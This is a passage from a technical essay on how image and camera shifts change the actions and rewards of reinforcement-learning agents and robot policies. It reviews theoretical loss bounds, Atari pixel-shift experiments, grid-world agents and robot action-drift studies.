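An experimenter could report this loss next to the L1 score. A DQN agent already estimates Q for every action. A PPO agent usually estimates only the value of a state, so the experimenter would have to try each action from a copy of the game and continue playing.

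### A shift that lasts the whole episode

A camera that someone knocks out of place usually stays there, so the shift affects every decision. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, provide a useful way to think about this case. Their benchmark is a side-scrolling platform game in which the experimenter can change the background, colours or lighting without changing the rules. They treat each visual change as a change of policy over the true states of the game:

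π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

Here ξ stands for the visual settings, and O_ξ(o | s) is the probability that the game draws state s as image o. If the game is equally likely to draw a state with either of two backgrounds, and the policy jumps with probability 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other, then the policy jumps in that state with probability 0.6.

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that, for a policy π that responds only to the current image, an agent using π on the images earns the same expected reward as an agent that sees the true state and uses π_ξ. The drop in expected reward after a visual change is therefore exactly the difference between the expected rewards of two policies playing the same game. If the game always draws a given state the same way, the score for a camera shift is the distance between those two policies in that state.

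A standard identity in reinforcement learning then gives the total loss. It adds up the single-decision losses over an episode:

V(s₀) − V_shift(s₀) = E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_a (p_t(a) − q_t(a)) · Q(s_t, a) ]

V(s₀) and V_shift(s₀) are the expected future rewards from the starting state with normal and shifted images, and γ again gives later rewards less weight. E is the average over episodes that the agent plays with shifted images. A sensitivity map usually uses frames from normal play, which may not represent these episodes well. If a shift makes a fish drift towards the border, much of the lost reward may come from decisions near the border, and the Bigfish protocol leaves those decisions out.

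Small changes in action probabilities can also add up. If two linked copies of an agent have a 1% chance of acting differently at each decision, the chance that they do so at least once in 100 decisions is 63%. In some games the copies soon end up in equally good positions anyway, but in others a single different action can decide the episode.

### An upper limit on the loss

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved a limit on this loss in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their setting, an adversary replaces the agent's observation of state s with another from a permitted set B(s). The agent acts on the false observation, while the game continues from the true state. For a camera shift, B(s) could contain every version of the image shifted by up to eight pixels.

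If V_adv is the expected future reward under the most damaging adversary, then

max_s [V(s) − V_adv(s)] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

where TV is the total variation distance, half the L1 score, and R_max is the size of the largest reward in a single step. At γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 2 × 9,901 = 19,802 times R_max.

The total reward of any policy lies between −100 and +100 times R_max, because the weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on add up to 100. The totals of two policies can therefore differ by at most 200 times R_max. The theorem adds information only when α times the distance is below this limit, which requires a distance below 200/19,802, or about 0.01, corresponding to an L1 score of about 0.02.

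| γ | α divided by R_max | Largest possible difference divided by R_max | Distance below which the theorem is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 182 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 200 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 1,998,002 | 2,000 | 0.001 |

If rewards are never negative, as in Bigfish, the largest possible difference is half as big, and so is the distance in the last column.

A better proof could not improve the limit much for very small distances, because in some games a small change in action probabilities really does lose about that much reward. For example, an agent might walk a narrow path on which every correct step earns 1 point. A wrong step drops it into a pit, where it loses 1 point on that step and on every later one. At γ = 0.99, a policy that never errs is worth 100 points. If shifted images make it step wrongly 1% of the time, its value falls to about −0.5. The L1 score is only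 0.02, but the drop in value is about half of the largest possible loss. In a game where every action has the same effect, a score of 2 would not reduce the value at all.

The theorem also uses the largest distance over all states and all permitted observations. A cell of a sensitivity map is an average, so it cannot replace that maximum. Even the highest score in a sample of frames may be below the maximum, because a state outside the sample may be worse.

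The theorem applies to camera shifts but not to scene shifts, which change the true state. The Bigfish maps show scene shifts, so we can't use the theorem to turn their scores into a limit on lost reward.

A policy with a small loss can also be a poor one. Zhang and colleagues describe a game with three states in which an adversary can reduce the best ordinary policy to zero reward by showing it the wrong states. A policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some reward, but it earns less than the ordinary policy when the observations are correct.

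### Atari frames shifted by one or two pixels

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, measured the loss directly by shifting what agents saw throughout whole episodes of five Atari games. The agents used double DQN, a version of DQN from 2016, and always took the action with the highest estimated value. To compare games, Korkmaz calculated

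impact = (S_normal − S_shifted) / (S_normal − S_min)

where S_min is the lowest score for the game. An impact of 1 means that the agent did as badly as possible.

| Game | Horizontal and vertical offset in pixels | Average score with shifted frames | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1, 1 | 13 | 0.985 |
| JamesBond | 0, 1 | 70 | 0.865 |
| Pong | 2, 1 | −21 | 1.0 |
| Riverraid | 1, 2 | 988 | 0.935 |
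| TimePilot | 2, 2 | 3,560 | 0.623 |

The lowest possible score in Pong is −21. TimePilot was the least affected game, and if its lowest score is 0, the agent normally scored about 9,400. The results are averages over ten runs. Those for JamesBond and TimePilot are the least certain, with standard errors in the impact of 0.14 and 0.20.

The shifts did as much damage as changes computed to mislead the network. One well-known method for computing such changes had slightly less impact than the shift in four games and much less in JamesBond, where its impact was 0.451. The shifted frames also looked more like the originals in all five games, according to a measure of visual similarity meant to match human judgement.

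Each game has its own offset, and Korkmaz aimed to move as few pixels as possible. The table therefore shows that very small damaging shifts exist, but not how much an average shift reduces reward. It also doesn't include how much the agents' preferences among actions changed, so it cannot show whether a sensitivity score would have predicted which games had the largest drops in reward.

Korkmaz also tested a remedy that Zhang and colleagues had developed from their theory. It penalises a network during training if a small change to the pixel values can alter its choice of action. After the same shifts, agents trained this way had an impact of 1.0 in both BankHeist and Pong, while ordinary agents had 0.989 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong. The penalty covers only images in which every pixel stays close to its original value, so it probably did not cover the shifted frames.

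### A grid agent whose view moves by one cell

Wibowo and colleagues tested a shift on agents that could keep learning afterwards. Each agent walks across a 30×30 grid to a goal while avoiding ten obstacles. It sees only the area around itself, as three layers that mark walls, obstacles and the goal. After 250 of 400 episodes, the researchers shifted this view by one cell horizontally and one cell vertically, with wrap-around at the edges.

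The table gives success rates averaged over five runs. Each rate is a moving average over the preceding 50 episodes.

| Algorithm | Average over the 50 episodes before the shift | Lowest after the shift | Average over the 150 episodes after the shift | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.958 | 0.168 | 0.440 | 0.612 |
| A2C | 0.813 | 0.332 | 0.556 | 0.652 |
| PPO | 0.733 | 0.540 | 0.756 | 0.900 |

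PPO appears to have performed best under the shift, but it was still improving when the shift came, so its higher average afterwards does not mean the shift was harmless. Because the agents kept learning, the results also mix the initial damage with the speed of recovery. Wibowo and colleagues report an "immediate shift impact" of between −0.008 and −0.016 for the three algorithms, but one episode can change a 50-episode average by at most 0.02. These small figures therefore do not show that the shift did little harm at first.

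More importantly, these agents needed to be sensitive to position. No layer of the view marks the agent, which is always at the centre, so moving the view by one cell changes the apparent distance from the agent to everything else. A goal one cell to the right may now appear two cells away, or directly under the agent. A policy that gave the same output for every shifted view could not choose a direction based on where the goal is. In games with a fixed view, such as Pong or Bigfish, a camera shift moves the player along with everything else, so their relative positions stay the same and a policy can safely ignore the shift.

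### Forward motion without success

How much a visual change appears to hurt performance also depends on how performance is measured. Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO agents on their platform game and tested them with altered images. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent travelled almost as far as in a perfect run.

Changing the colours or adding noise and similar filters reduced the average distance by only 12%, but cut the success rate from 0.83 to 0.11. Recolouring the platforms reduced the distance by 4% and the success rate from 0.86 to 0.32. The agents kept moving forward but often failed to finish. These figures use each run's best value during training, so they may understate the drop for an agent saved at an arbitrary time.

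A policy that always runs right and jumps ignores the image, so visual changes cannot affect it. It succeeds 59% of the time, far more often than the trained agents do with filters. However, its return is about −5,000, compared with about −650 for those agents, because it loses points for every jump. Which policy performs better therefore depends on whether one measures success rate or return.

None of these tests moved the image, and Cherepanov and colleagues leave geometric shifts to future work. They did train PPO on randomly cropped and resized images, and it failed to learn the game, although it did learn when random coloured patches covered parts of the image. They conclude that cropping and resizing disrupted the screen positions that the agent needs to judge cliffs and time its jumps. Resizing changes distances as well as positions, so the failure does not show that training with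 pure shifts would be harmful.

### Does a change in action predict failure?

Recent work on robots comes closer to testing this. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, compared a robot policy's actions for pairs of images that showed the same situation with and without a distracting visual change. They call the average difference action drift:

d = average over time steps of ‖N(a_changed) − N(a_clean)‖

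where N puts every motor command on a common scale and ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance. The policies had learned by imitating demonstrations. One passed a cube between two simulated arms, and the other stacked one cube on another. The changes affected the table and background, the lighting, nearby objects that the robot should ignore, and the surface under the cubes. There were 22 conditions, some of which combined several changes.

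The policies succeeded 96% and 90% of the time with clean images, but 30% and 32% on average across the 22 conditions. Conditions with more action drift also tended to have more failures. The rank correlation was 0.88 for passing the cube and 0.95 for stacking, where 1 means both measures rank the conditions in the same order.

Action change therefore predicted failure well in these experiments, but the results only compare conditions for one policy at a time. They do not show that a policy whose actions change less will outperform another, or predict which individual attempts will fail. Stronger visual changes probably increase both action change and failure, so a useful control would be to check whether the difference between the images alone predicts failure equally well.

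D'urso and colleagues also used drift to choose extra training examples. With 20 examples for the cube-passing task, average success across the changed conditions was 56% when they chose at random, 74% when they chose the examples with the most drift, and 96% when they chose examples that covered many different kinds of change in the robot's actions. With 30 examples for stacking, the figures were 60%, 63% and 76%, so choosing by the size of the drift alone was only slightly better than choosing at random. The averages come from three training runs, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance.

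They also warn that a large drift may be a valid alternative action or one the robot can recover from. A small drift can still lead to hesitation or to errors that build up later.

### Training a robot to act the same from two views

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, changed how much a policy's actions differed between camera views instead of only measuring the difference. Their policy receives a camera image and a written instruction, and turns random numbers step by step into a sequence of robot movements. For each moment in a demonstration, the researchers rendered the same simulated state from the normal camera position and from another one. They penalised the difference between the steps that the policy took to generate movements for the two views.

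| Training | Success with the normal camera | Success with moved cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Normal camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Both views, no penalty | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Both views with penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Both views, penalty on mismatched states | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement came from training on both views. The penalty added another 7.4 percentage points with the same images, which is good evidence that reducing the disagreement helped. Penalising differences between unrelated states greatly worsened performance, because a robot should usually act differently in different situations.

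On a real robot with camera positions not used in training, the penalty raised successes from 48 to 67 out of 90. With familiar camera positions, there were 80 successes without the penalty and 79 with it. But in a simulation with training views from only 0° and 8° of elevation, the policy with the penalty did worse at 15° than the one without it.

Another approach limits how much visual detail reaches the part of the network that chooses actions. *IronMan* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.1% success with this method on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 68.7% for the best alternative tested. Huang and colleagues used the same benchmark, but the two results are not comparable because theirs covers only camera changes and a robot without its wrist camera, while the *IronMan* figure covers seven kinds of change. A higher success rate also does not by itself show that the robot's actions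 changed less.

### Moving a camera is not the same as shifting an image

When a camera moves sideways, an object's shift in the image depends on its distance:

shift in pixels = f · t / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, t is the distance the camera moves, and Z is the distance from the camera to the object. With f = 200 and a move of 5 centimetres, a cup half a metre away shifts by 20 pixels and a wall two metres away by 5. A flat image shift would move both by the same amount. Moving a camera further away also makes objects look smaller, which no flat shift can do.

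A small turn of the camera is closer to a flat shift, because it moves near and distant objects by about the same amount. With the same focal length, a turn of one degree moves the middle of the image by about 3.5 pixels. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained only on the normal camera succeeded 46% of the time when the camera turned, 13% when it moved around the scene and 1% when its distance changed. These results fit the idea that turning is the mildest change, but the researchers did not match the sizes of the changes.

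A new viewpoint can also hide information, and consistent actions cannot make up for what the camera does not see. In one real task, the robot had to take headphones off a stand, and some new camera positions hid the thin headband. Even with the penalty, 16 of 30 attempts from new positions failed, mostly during the gripper's final alignment.

### Measuring scores and rewards together

The robot studies therefore support a link between changed actions and failure, but they do not establish one for pixel shifts in games. A direct test in Bigfish would have agents play whole episodes with every frame shifted by the same offset, record the lost reward, and calculate sensitivity scores on frames from the same episodes. Comparing the scores with the lost reward across offsets, and between Impala and Impoola, would show whether a higher score goes with a larger loss.

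This test needs a camera shift because the game state must stay the same. The shift exposes a strip at one edge of the image and removes content at the opposite edge. Some of the lost reward would then come from missing information, so offsets of one or two pixels, which remove little content, would give the clearest result.
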